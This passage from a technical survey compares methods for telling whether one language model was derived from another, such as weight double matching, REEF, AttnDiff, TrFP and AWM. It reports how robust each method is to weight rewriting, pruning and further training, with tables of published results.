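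If the copier instead multiplies both U and D by −1, the outputs stay the same, but every unit's up values have a cosine of −1 with their true counterparts, so the assignment excludes the correct pairs. The gate pairing stays correct but the up pairing becomes useless, and the two should no longer agree. Zhu and colleagues state that the test withstands every rewriting on their list, which allows any nonzero constant, so the constants in their experiment were presumably positive. Taking the absolute value of the cosines for U fixes the problem with negative factors. Even without this fix, flipping the signs for only half the units would not help the copier much, because the other half would still agree.

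### The conjecture behind the test

The algebra above proves that the two pairings change in the same way under the listed rewritings, but it does not rule out some other rewriting that changes them differently. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that, in general, one can reorder the rows of G and keep the MLP's output only by reordering the rows of U in the same way.

With ReLU activations, the function a network computes largely fixes which up row belongs to which gate row. A unit contributes nothing where its gate value is negative and starts to contribute where that value crosses zero. The output bends at this boundary, and the sharpness of the bend at each point is proportional to the unit's up value there. If a copier paired the gate row with a different up row, the bend would change along the boundary, and no other unit could correct it unless it had the same boundary. SiLU and GELU have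 no sharp bend, so for them this argument is only a guide.

Even with ReLU there are exceptions, such as a unit whose column in D is zero, which can have any up row. The conjecture also concerns one MLP with its inputs and outputs held fixed, but a copier might change several layers together. Zhu and colleagues call their goal of covering every output-preserving transformation "aspirational", because nobody can list them all. Zhang and Goldstein make the same admission about their own list, and note that some changes may preserve the outputs only for particular weights.

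### Whether independent models give unrelated pairings

Proving the conjecture would not turn the result into a p-value. The conjecture is about missing a copy, whereas a p-value depends on how often independent models give false positives. Two independent models trained on similar text may learn some of the same units. For example, if unit 7 of one model and unit 200 of another both respond to dates and have similar gate and up values, both searches will pair them even though neither model inherited anything from the other.

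The exact permutation test, which relies on positions, avoids this problem. But it can't calibrate the double matching because every reordered copy would score the same as the original, as happens with singular values.

The case for treating the result like a p-value is therefore empirical. Zhu and colleagues computed the result for the 141 independent pairs among their 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, and the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, both for single blocks and for whole models. All 69 related pairs scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The 141 pairs amount to fewer than 141 independent trials, because the 21 models derive from six base models. But the even spread still limits how many units independent models can have in common. If the matches agreed on just 1 per cent of the units in each of 32 blocks because the models shared those units, the combined value would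 typically fall below one in a million.

Among the unrelated models, the most similar pairs gave the lowest values. For the two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different random starts, the value was 0.809 after 100 million tokens, 0.443 after 1 billion, 0.343 after 10 billion and 0.027 after 18 billion. Against Llama 2 7B, Meta's first Llama 7B scored 0.049, OpenLLaMA 0.286 and AmberChat 0.941. Chance could easily produce all of these values, but the OLMo values would also fall steadily if the two models' units were slowly converging. Training the OLMo pair for longer would help to decide between these explanations. For now, models should be judged related only when the value is far below 0.01, as it easily is for the related pairs.

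### Retraining a layer from scratch

Nobody can test every possible rewriting, so Zhu and colleagues used training to search for one. They replaced one MLP in Vicuna 1.5 with a randomly initialized MLP of twice the width, left the other layers unchanged, and trained the new MLP for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old one's outputs on random Gaussian inputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 blocks and compared each new MLP with the one in the same block of Llama 2 7B. They reasoned that if very different weights could produce the same outputs and evade detection, training from a random start would be as likely to find those weights as ones close to the original.

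| Retrained block | Final training error | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (strongest result) | 0.0026 | 10⁻⁶¹⁴ |
| 1 | 0.0048 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁹ |
| 14 | 0.0066 | 10⁻³²³ |
| 32 | 0.0114 | 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| 31 (weakest result) | 2.313 | 10⁻²⁶ |

The test detected all 32. Block 31 is the outlier in both columns. Its error was almost 200 times the next highest, so the new MLP had not learned to imitate the old one well, but enough units still agreed for the test to detect it.

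This is good evidence that gated MLPs with nearly the same function tend to have nearly the same units. It is weaker evidence that this would hold for a determined copier, who would fit the outputs while penalising agreement with the original's units during training. Gradient descent may also favour familiar kinds of weights even where others would give nearly the same outputs.

Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, distilled weights count as independent of the teacher's. The retrained block is distilled, since it started from fresh random weights and learned from another layer's outputs, yet the test still finds a relation. The test therefore responds to what a layer computes, whether or not its weights were inherited. The retrained Vicuna as a whole is still a derived model, because 31 of its MLPs and all its attention layers descend from Llama 2. Ordinary distillation should not trigger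 the test, since a student that imitates only the final outputs can distribute the computation across its layers differently. A student trained to reproduce its teacher's internal values layer by layer might well trigger it, but nobody has reported trying this.

### Finding which blocks a model inherited

The test compares lists of values over the same tokens, so the two models can have residual streams of different widths. They can also have different numbers of hidden units. Zhu and colleagues then pad the smaller set with rows of zeros. (An investigator should leave these rows out of the correlation, because a program that breaks ties in a fixed order could pair them the same way both times.)

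The test can compare every block of one model with every block of another to find which ones correspond. Meta says it made Llama 3.2 3B and 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues used the test to identify the blocks Meta kept, counting a pair as a match if its value was below 10⁻⁴. They did the same for three other pruned models, with thresholds of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹⁰.

| Pruned model | Larger model | Blocks with a match | Matching blocks in the larger model |
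|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 28 | All except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 of 16 | 1–6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 31, 32 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | 32 of 32 | All |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | 23 of 24 | 1–8, 10, 12, 16–22, 25, 27–29, 31, 32 |
| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B Depth | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 16 | 1–15, 32 |

In all five pruned models, the matches keep the blocks in order. The gaps in the 3B model are regular, so Meta apparently dropped every sixth block from the eleventh on. Comparing 32 blocks with 28 takes 896 tests. At a threshold of 10⁻⁴, fewer than one in ten such sets of tests would contain a false match by chance.

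Meta reduced each MLP from 14,336 hidden units in the 8B model to 8,192 in the 3B model. In the first block, the 3B model's units pair with units spread over the whole range of the 8B model, so Meta did not simply keep the first 8,192.

Double matching found no match for blocks 12, 13 and 14 of the 1B model, perhaps because pruning and the training after it had changed the units too much. These blocks almost certainly came from blocks of the 8B model. The pattern of every third block suggests blocks 24, 27 and 30, and Zhang and Goldstein's method assigned them to the same three.

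Part of the trouble may be that the Spearman correlation is too insensitive for this purpose. It depends on the distance between unit numbers, which has no meaning. With 8,192 units, roughly 340 must agree before the p-value drops below 10⁻⁴. Counting the agreeing units would be much more sensitive. The chance that two random pairings agree on at least k units is no more than 1/k!, so eight agreements would be enough. But eight units that two independent models both happened to learn would also be enough, so a count would need careful calibration on independent models.

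According to the abstract of Zhu and colleagues' paper, the test also found the layers that the hybrid model StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares with Mistral 7B. But the published values for that pair come from the position-by-position method applied to single matrices. Ahmed's *LLM Model Tracing*, the code repository for the paper, also has separate scripts for matching blocks and for comparing hybrid models. In the first block, the query and value matrices matched strongly, the key matrices gave 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the attention output matrices 0.010 and the down matrices 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰, while the gate and up matrices showed no relation. The rows of the down matrix D correspond to residual coordinates, so its low value shows that these coordinates line up in the two models, not that hidden units survived. Double matching would be the natural next step because it could show whether StripedHyena's developers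 replaced the gate and up rows or only reordered them.

### Models without a gate

The plain MLP of GPT-2, D s(Ux), has only one matrix in front of the activation function, so there is nothing to match a second time. Zhu and colleagues get around this by training a gated MLP to stand in for the plain one. For each model, the stand-in starts from random weights and learns to reproduce the original MLP's outputs on Gaussian inputs, this time for 30,000 steps. They then apply the double matching to the two stand-ins. They tried it on the first MLP of several models:

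| Pair | Related? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT2_PMC, a fine-tune | Yes | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| GPT-2 and artgpt2tox, a fine-tune | Yes | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Yes | 1 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| The original GPT and GPT-2 | No | 0.359 |
| The original GPT and DistilGPT2 | No | 0.770 |
| The original GPT and Llama 3.2 1B | No | 0.481 |

Zhu and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that this works. The two stand-ins share no weights with each other or with the models they imitate, so whatever the test detects must come from the functions that the original layers compute. This is consistent with the retraining experiment. However, three independent pairs and one layer per model provide little data for estimating a false positive rate, and an investigator relying on this version would want to test many more.

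### What the test requires and what it leaves open

The investigator needs both sets of weights and enough computing power to run both models. The lists of gate and up values must also refer to the same tokens, so if the tokenizers split the text differently, the investigator has to line up the pieces first. Matching also takes a fair amount of computation. One block of Llama 2 7B requires 121 million cosine similarities for the gate values and as many again for the up values, and comparing every block of Llama 3.1 8B with every block of Llama 3.2 3B means solving 1,792 assignment problems. Zhang and Goldstein's method runs neither model and loads only one pair of matrices at a time, so it is the less demanding choice when nobody has disguised the suspect model.

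Swapping the two models leaves the same units in agreement, so the test can't show which model came from the other. Vicuna 1.5 and Code Llama, which both descend from Llama 2, score below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ against each other, just as each does against Llama 2. A low value therefore can't distinguish a parent and its fine-tune from two fine-tunes of the same parent. The block maps don't show the direction either, since a developer can build a larger model out of a smaller one. We know from Meta's announcement that Llama 3.2 3B came from the 8B model, and not the reverse.

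## Comparing activations and outputs instead of weights

Double matching works only if the copied layers keep recognisable hidden units. An investigator can also compare two models' outputs on the same text, or their activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes to produce an output. Rewriting the weights without changing the outputs gives a copier little protection against this comparison, because it at most rotates the residual stream. But models with no common origin can also have similar outputs and activations.

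### How close two models' outputs are

By definition, no output-preserving transformation can fool a comparison of outputs. Zhu and colleagues ran such a comparison alongside their tests of weights, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities that two models give to the next token. For two lists of probabilities p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ).

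The divergence is 0 if the lists are equal and reaches its maximum, log 2, if no token has a positive probability in both. Suppose one model gives two tokens the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5. Then m is (0.6, 0.4) and the divergence is about 0.021. Zhu and colleagues report the logarithm of the divergence, so a more negative number means more similar outputs.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Log of the divergence |
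|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (first generation) | No | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 |
| Code Llama | Yes | −10.62 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | −10.40 |
| Orca 2 | Yes | −10.34 |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 |

The model closest to Llama 2 is the first Llama, an independent model. Code Llama descends from Llama 2 but diverges from it about 1.6 times as much as the first Llama does, if the logarithms are natural. Of the 16 possible pairs of one related and one independent model from the table, the related model is closer to Llama 2 in only 7, slightly fewer than the 8 expected by chance.

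Training pushes every language model towards the probabilities with which words follow one another in real text, so two good models resemble each other. Fine-tuning, by contrast, is meant to change a model's outputs, and Code Llama's developers trained it on a large amount of code. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts, and the log divergence between them ranged from −11.03 to −11.81. The two models were closer to each other than Llama 2 is to any of its derivatives in the table, although figures for models with different vocabularies are not strictly comparable. The lowest value came after only 100 million tokens of training, when both models had probably learned little beyond how common each word is.

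The same difficulty arises with Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model without naming a base model. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from one-word answers, compared Palmyra X5's answers to 96 questions with those of other models. The closest match by a wide margin was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, whose own closest match was Palmyra X5. The paper concludes that the two models answer alike, which does not prove that one derives from the other. Writer's service also bills 243 input tokens for a one-line question, so hidden instructions may be shaping the answers.

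Outputs that match almost exactly are much stronger evidence of copying than outputs that are only similar. When Sweeney reordered models' weights, no output score changed by more than about 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic. Separately trained models do not agree that closely on every input, and neither do a teacher and its distilled student. A suspect model that does is almost certainly a copy, even if its weights look different. But a copier can remove this evidence with a little fine-tuning, which leaves the outputs similar but no longer nearly identical.

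### REEF

Activations carry more information than outputs, and the best-known fingerprint based on them is REEF (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *REEF* first trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones using activations from layer 18 of Llama 2 7B. When given activations from other models, the classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time on models fine-tuned from Llama 2 and about 50 per cent on Mistral 7B, which is no better than guessing. But such a classifier accepts only vectors with 4,096 coordinates, and someone who copies the model can make it fail by reordering the coordinates.

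REEF avoids both problems by comparing the relations between prompts:

1. Run the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, through both models.
2. Record one activation vector per sample at layer 18. These vectors form the rows of a matrix X for one model and Y for the other.
3. Compute the CKA of X and Y. A high value suggests descent.

CKA uses the activations only through XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between the vectors of different samples. Rotating the residual stream leaves these dot products unchanged, just as turning the rotary pairs does in AWM.

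Zhang and colleagues prove that CKA withstands reorderings and uniform scaling, but their algebra also works for every rotation. The copier's other changes, to hidden units, attention heads and norm gains, do not alter the residual stream. REEF should therefore withstand all six transformations on Zhu and colleagues' list, as well as the maps between V and O. However, the investigator has to record the residual stream itself, because new norm gains would stretch the coordinates of a normalised vector unevenly, and that can change the CKA score.

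The paper's test of reordering is hard to interpret. REEF scored 1.0000 on reordered versions of three models, as the theorem predicts, but a method that compares outputs scored 0.0000. That method could not have scored 0.0000 if the reordering had preserved the outputs, so the test must have shuffled something without compensating for it elsewhere. The low scores of competing methods are therefore little evidence of how they handle a working copy.

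Models derived from Llama 2 7B had an average similarity to it of 0.9585, while unrelated models averaged 0.2361. The gap was much smaller in later tests on other models.

### Why unrelated models have similar activations

Suppose two prompts are about medicine and one is about football. Most language models will give the medical prompts similar vectors and the football prompt a different one. The dot products in XXᵀ then follow the same pattern in every such model, even if the models share no weights. CKA measures how closely these patterns match.

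Ordinary CKA also has a bias, the same one that led Zeng and colleagues to use the unbiased version in AWM. For two independent matrices of random numbers with n rows and d columns, its value is roughly

d / (d + n).

With 200 prompts and 8,192 coordinates, this gives 0.976. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same figure on random data, and 0.001 with the unbiased version. The bias is much smaller for real activations, because they vary mainly along a few directions. In a pool of 14 models, the correction lowered the average for unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646.

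The remaining similarity comes from the models. Tang and colleagues used the unbiased version to compare seven base models from separate training runs, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46. The architecture and the prompts therefore account for part of the resemblance, and training adds to it. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was closer to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

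REEF may have found a much lower average for unrelated models because it used Llama 2 as the parent. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) also found low values, 0.37 and 0.42, between Llama 2's chat version and the independent models Amber and OpenLLaMA. But it found 0.91 between ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3 8B, which come from different companies, and 0.86 between Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B.

These values also cast doubt on one of REEF's reported successes. FuseLLM-7B is derived from Llama 2, and its only link to OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B is that it learned to imitate their outputs. REEF gave it a similarity of 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT-7B, and Zhang and colleagues count both as correctly identified sources. Both would be false positives under the statistical definition of independence, and unrelated models often score that high anyway. For FuseChat-7B, another model of this kind, the paper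 reports similarities of 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991 with three of its teachers. The same three numbers appear in the same table for pruned versions of Llama 2, so they look like a copying error.

### Groups of neurons that are active together

Three methods from 2026 are meant to record something more specific to one model. FNF, the functional network fingerprint, is based on brain research in which scientists look for regions that are active at the same time. Liu and colleagues run ten passages from Wikipedia through both models and record the output of a transformer block at every token. They then use independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of coordinates in each model that tend to be active together. Averaging a group's coordinates at each token gives an activity curve for that group over the passage.

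The method calculates the Spearman correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, averages each pair's correlations over the passages, and keeps the highest of the 64 × 64 results. Liu and colleagues treat correlations above 0.5 as strong. Llama 2 7B and its chat version scored 0.95. The chat version scored 0.30 with Amber and 0.21 with OpenLLaMA. ChatGLM2 and Llama 3 scored 0.32, whereas CKA gave the same pair 0.91.

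The highest of 4,096 correlations will be above zero even for unrelated models, so an investigator needs to know how high it usually is for such models. Factors other than inherited weights also raise the score. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.58 with Qwen1.5-7B and 0.54 with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Liu and colleagues regard these results as correct because the models belong to one family, but models in one family need not share weights.

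Reordering the coordinates moves the members of each group without changing the group's curve, and scores stayed above 0.99 when Liu and colleagues tried this on three models. They did not test a rotation, which is a greater threat because it mixes coordinates from different groups, so the analysis may find other groups with other curves.

### Changes in attention

AttnDiff (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *ATTNDIFF*) records how a model's attention shifts when one word in a prompt changes. A typical pair of prompts is "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each head in each layer, the method subtracts one prompt's table of attention shares from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 3,072 numbers per pair of prompts. The method then uses CKA to compare two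 models' numbers across 60 pairs.

The attention shares do not change when a copier rotates the stream, replaces the norm gains or rewrites the matrices inside a head. Reordering the heads only changes the order of the 3,072 numbers, which does not affect CKA. AttnDiff should therefore withstand the same rewritings as REEF.

AttnDiff reports similarities above 0.98 for derived models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones. In its larger test, at a threshold of 0.25, it recognised all 36 related models, but only 82 per cent of the models it flagged were related, so it also flagged 8 of the 33 unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues later measured an average similarity of 0.751 for unrelated pairs.

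The two groups used different models and probably different prompts, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. High scores may arise partly because some changes of wording disturb attention more than others in any model. An early change, for instance, can affect every later token in the prompt. The bias of ordinary CKA may also contribute, since 60 pairs are few compared with 3,072 numbers. *ATTNDIFF* found that unrelated models look more alike when the method uses 15 pairs or fewer, which would fit this explanation.

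### The path through the layers

TrFP, the trajectory fingerprint, looks at how far each layer moves the residual stream. Tang and colleagues run 200 prompts through a model and record the stream at the last token, from the embedding h₀ to the state after each layer, h₁, h₂ and so on. They compute three numbers for every prompt and layer:

- the size of the layer's update relative to its input, ρₗ = ‖hₗ − hₗ₋₁‖ / ‖hₗ₋₁‖;
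- the change in this ratio from the previous layer, ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁, which they set to 0 for the first layer;
- the distance from the start, ‖hₗ − h₀‖.

Suppose the stream starts at (3, 4), moves to (6, 8) and then to (6, 4). The first layer adds a vector of length 5 to one of length 5, so its ratio is 1 and the distance from the start is 5. The second adds a vector of length 4 to one of length 10, so its ratio is 0.4. The change in ratio is −0.6, and the distance from the start falls to 3.

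Next, Tang and colleagues subtract the average over all prompts at each layer, leaving only how each prompt differs from the others. They put the three kinds of number on a common scale, compute the cosine similarity between the two models' triples for each prompt and layer, and average the results. If the models have different depths, they compare layers at the same relative depth. For Llama 2 7B, the fingerprint has only 19,200 numbers.

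All three quantities are lengths or are computed from lengths, which rotations preserve. Tang and colleagues state the result only for reorderings, but their proof for the residual stream requires just orthogonality, so it holds for any rotation.

The tests covered TrFP and five other methods on seven model families with eight versions each, for a total of 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. One of the five, the plain cosine similarity of the weights, which many papers call PCS, could not handle quantized models, so its results cover fewer pairs. CREF, an earlier method by some of the researchers who developed TrFP, records how models respond along directions that represent chosen concepts.

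| Method | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs called related | Average, unrelated | Average, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of weights | 8.3% | None | 0.034 | 0.906 |
| HuRef's products | 6.1% | None | 0.003 | 0.933 |
| REEF | None | All | 0.728 | 0.889 |
| CREF | None | 97.9% | 0.692 | 0.898 |
| AttnDiff | None | 71.4% | 0.751 | 0.988 |
| TrFP | None | None | 0.248 | 0.887 |

These error rates are for a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold would reduce REEF's errors somewhat, but its scores for related and unrelated models overlap, so no threshold could separate them all.

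TrFP made no mistakes, but the 672 pairs are weaker evidence than 672 independent trials would be. The models come from seven families, which form only 21 pairs of families, and the versions within a family resemble one another. If each pair of families counts as one trial, the result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 13 per cent. Unrelated models also scored 0.248 on average, far above their scores under the two methods that use weights, so independent models seem to respond to the same prompts in somewhat similar ways. TrFP has no p-value to show how often unrelated models might score above 0.5.

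In their developers' tests, FNF, AttnDiff and TrFP also recognised nearly all pruned or restructured copies, and AttnDiff and TrFP largely withstood training designed to evade them.

### Four ways of reordering a model

Tang and colleagues also compared the methods on reordered copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They shuffled the MLPs' hidden units, the coordinates inside attention, the coordinates of the residual stream, and all three together, each with three random seeds. The models ran in bfloat16, so rounding could cause small differences. For every method except the cosine of the weights, the table gives the lower of the two models' scores.

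| What they reordered | Cosine of weights, Qwen | Cosine of weights, Llama | HuRef's products | REEF | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 0.590 | 0.372 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Attention | 0.555 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Residual stream | 0.474 | 0.043 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| All three | 0.094 | 0.043 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

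The cosine similarity of the weights falls furthest when most of the weights change position. Shuffling only the hidden units leaves the attention matrices and embeddings in place, so those still match. Reordering the residual stream moves most of the weights, so Qwen's score of 0.474 after that change looks too high. Qwen's attention layers contain bias terms, which are added to the queries, keys and values and stay in place when only the stream is reordered. If these terms are large, they could explain the score.

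The proof that reordering queries and keys is harmless assumes attention without rotary encoding, but both of these models use it. The scores near 1 suggest that Tang and colleagues used only reorderings that rotary encoding allows.

HuRef's products did as well as the activation methods because they cancel reorderings by design. This test did not include new norm gains, which broke HuRef's products in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, or a rotation of the residual stream. Based on the algebra, REEF, AttnDiff and TrFP should withstand both changes better. An investigator who suspects a rewritten copy could therefore use TrFP to find candidates and then check them by double matching, which is less likely to mistake independent models for related ones.

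### Identifying a model from its text

Text alone is a less stable source of evidence. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, could tell apart distilled models and different adaptations of one base model by their writing, but less well after altering wording and other surface features. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model continuing a conversation begun by another model took on the first model's style. When DeepSeek's model took over from Claude Sonnet, a classifier detected the switch at a rate of 0.72, compared with 0.97 when DeepSeek's model had written the whole conversation. For Claude Haiku taking over from Sonnet, the rate fell from 0.87 to 0.54.

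### Reading weights and outputs together

An investigator learns more from comparing both weights and outputs than from comparing either alone. In the table below, weights are "alike" if they match in a position-by-position test, so a rewritten copy counts as "not alike". Whether outputs are similar or different is a matter of judgement, unless they agree exactly.

| Weights | Outputs | What this implies about origin | Example, compared with Llama 2 7B |
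|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Alike | The models share an origin. One may be a copy or a light fine-tune of the other, or both may have the same parent. | Vicuna 1.5 |
| Alike | Not alike | The models share an origin, and later training or editing changed what at least one of them does. | Llemma |
| Not alike | Alike | The origin is open. If the outputs agree up to rounding, the suspect is almost certainly a rewritten copy. If they are only similar, it may be a rewritten and fine-tuned copy, a distilled student or a separately trained model, and the investigator needs a test that withstands rewriting. | Llama 2 with rewritten weights (exact agreement); the first Llama 7B (similar outputs) |
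| Not alike | Not alike | Nothing points to a shared origin, but a copier could have rewritten the weights and then trained the model further. | OpenLLaMA |

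## Further training, pruning, restructuring and deliberate evasion

Most derived models have gone through more than a rewriting of their weights. Their developers have trained them further, cut parts out or added new ones, so their outputs differ from the original's. Zeng and colleagues describe such a copy as a rewritten original plus an error. If A is a matrix of the original model and B the matching matrix of the copy, then

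B = LAR + E,

where L and R are the copier's output-preserving changes, and E holds everything that later training or editing has added. A fingerprint has to cancel L and R and still recognise A underneath E.

### Why the original shows through

Suppose the investigator has already undone L and R. Let e be the length of E divided by the length of A. If E is perpendicular to A, the cosine similarity between A and A + E is

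1/√(1 + e²).

For example, A = (3, 4) and E = (−4, 3) both have length 5, so e = 1. Their sum is (−1, 7), and its cosine with A is 0.71.

Two unrelated vectors of only two numbers each often have a cosine as large as 0.71 by chance. Two unrelated 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, with 16.8 million entries each, typically have a cosine within about 0.00024 of zero. Adding an error ten times as long as A still leaves a cosine of 0.1 with A, and adding one a hundred times as long leaves 0.01, which is about 40 times what chance typically produces for matrices of this size.

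To remove A, the error would have to contain −A, which training is unlikely to produce because the old weights make the model work. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, comes closest. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, about 37 per cent of the old weights would remain after 100,000 steps if the gradients restored nothing. But shrinking A does not change its direction, so the cosine falls only to the extent that new content grows relative to what remains of A.

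Tang and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.53 between the weights of Llama 2 7B and Code Llama, which had 500 billion tokens of further training. By the formula, the new part of the weights is about 1.6 times as long as the part that still points in the old direction. Despite this large change, the cosine is still too high to be due to chance.

HuRef's products lose the signal sooner because each is made from four matrices. If all four kept a cosine of 0.53 and their errors were unrelated, the product would keep about 0.53⁴, or 0.08. Published HuRef scores for this pair vary widely. Tang and colleagues report 0.018, Zhang and colleagues, who developed AttnDiff, report 0.511, and Zeng and colleagues' results imply about 0.23. The groups may have chosen different tokens or scaled the products differently, so a HuRef threshold is safe only with the program used to set it.

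### AWM's benchmark

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM, which lines up the residual coordinates before comparing Q and K, on 60 related and 90 independent pairs. The related pairs cover six kinds of modification, with ten pairs each:

- supervised fine-tuning, on examples of good answers;
- continued pretraining, on up to 5.5 trillion tokens of text;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers;
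- extension to images, video or sound;
- pruning;
- upcycling into a mixture-of-experts model.

The independent pairs come from ten models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion, with every model compared with the others of its size. The table shows how many related pairs each method finds when its threshold is strict enough to flag none of the 90 independent pairs. The last row gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation.

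| Modification | AWM | HuRef | Standard deviations | Cosine of weights | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Continued pretraining | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Images, video or sound | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Pruning | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Upcycling | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All 60 pairs | 60 | 52 | 45 | 26 | 18 |
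| AUC | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.860 | 0.778 |

The standard deviations are the layer statistics that Yoon and colleagues used against Huawei. They tie with HuRef on AUC but detect fewer copies when no false positives are allowed, and the second measure matters more when accusing someone of copying. Plain cosine similarity does surprisingly badly on fine-tuned models, whose weights usually stay close to the original. Some of these models have a few added tokens, which can misalign the weights when they are compared as one long list.

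REEF, which compares activations, has the opposite problem from HuRef. It scores related models high, but independent pairs also averaged 42 per cent among the smaller models and 47 per cent among the larger ones, and some scored above 95 per cent. AWM's highest score for an independent pair was 1.5 per cent.

HuRef performs worst after continued pretraining. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training Qwen2.5-7B on another 5.5 trillion tokens, almost three times as many as Meta used for all of Llama 2. HuRef's score for this pair is only 0.57 standard deviations from the average for independent pairs, too close to be usable evidence of descent. AWM's score is 135 standard deviations away. An exact copy, with a similarity of 100 per cent, is 355 away, so the Coder model's similarity must be about 38 per cent. The extra training changed most of what AWM measures, but the remaining similarity is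 still far higher than that of any independent model.

AWM's weakest result, for Llama 3.2 1B against Llama 3 8B, is 12.14 standard deviations above the average for independent models, which converts to a similarity of only about 3.8 per cent. The highest independent score, 1.5 per cent, is 4 standard deviations above that average, whereas the highest of 90 draws from a bell curve would usually be about 2.5 above it. A separation of 12 is therefore weaker evidence than bell-curve probabilities would suggest, although the result is still above every independent score.

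Pruning alone doesn't explain the weak result. NVIDIA also pruned a Llama model to make its two 4-billion-parameter Minitron models, and both are more than 340 standard deviations from the average independent pair, compared with 106 for Llama 3.2 3B. Meta probably trained its pruned models for much longer afterward, and Zeng and colleagues list the 8B model's outputs among the training data. Pruning followed by long training seems to weaken a weight fingerprint more than either step alone.

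Zeng and colleagues chose the pairs themselves, and the 60 related pairs are less varied than you might expect. Six of the ten upcycled models are versions of LLaMA-MoE, all made from Llama 2 7B, and six of the ten pruned models are versions of Sheared-LLaMA. One Mixtral model appears twice, as a descendant of Mistral 7B and as a descendant of Mixtral. Another entry lists an almost perfect match between a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and Qwen2.5-7B, but the parent appears to be mislabelled.

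AWM's success on these 60 copies doesn't show that it will detect other kinds. Its false positive rate could still be about 3 per cent despite zero errors on 90 pairs of independent models, especially as each model appears in nine of those pairs.

### Fine-tuned and pruned copies

Tang and colleagues tested TrFP, which records how far each layer moves the residual stream, on much the same family of Llama 2 derivatives:

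| Derived from Llama 2 7B by | Cosine of weights | HuRef's products | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 370 million tokens (Vicuna 1.5) | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Further training, 13 billion tokens (Chinese-LLaMA 2) | 0.928 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| Further training, 500 billion tokens (Code Llama) | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.999 |
| Further training, 700 billion tokens (Llemma) | 0.508 | 0.016 | 1.000 |
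| Pruning to 2.7 billion parameters | 0.030 | 0.572 | 0.910 |
| Pruning to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.023 | 0.450 | 0.884 |
| Pruning to 1.3 billion, then further training | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.885 |

The weight cosine falls almost to zero after structured pruning, but for a different reason than it falls after training. Structured pruning removes whole rows and columns, so the remaining weights move to new positions and no longer line up with their counterparts. Their values change much less. AWM searches for the coordinates that still correspond, and its separation of 297.5 for the further-trained 1.3-billion-parameter model implies a similarity of about 84 per cent with Llama 2. Pruning that only sets individual weights to zero leaves the positions unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues measured weight cosines of about 0.96 for three models pruned this way.

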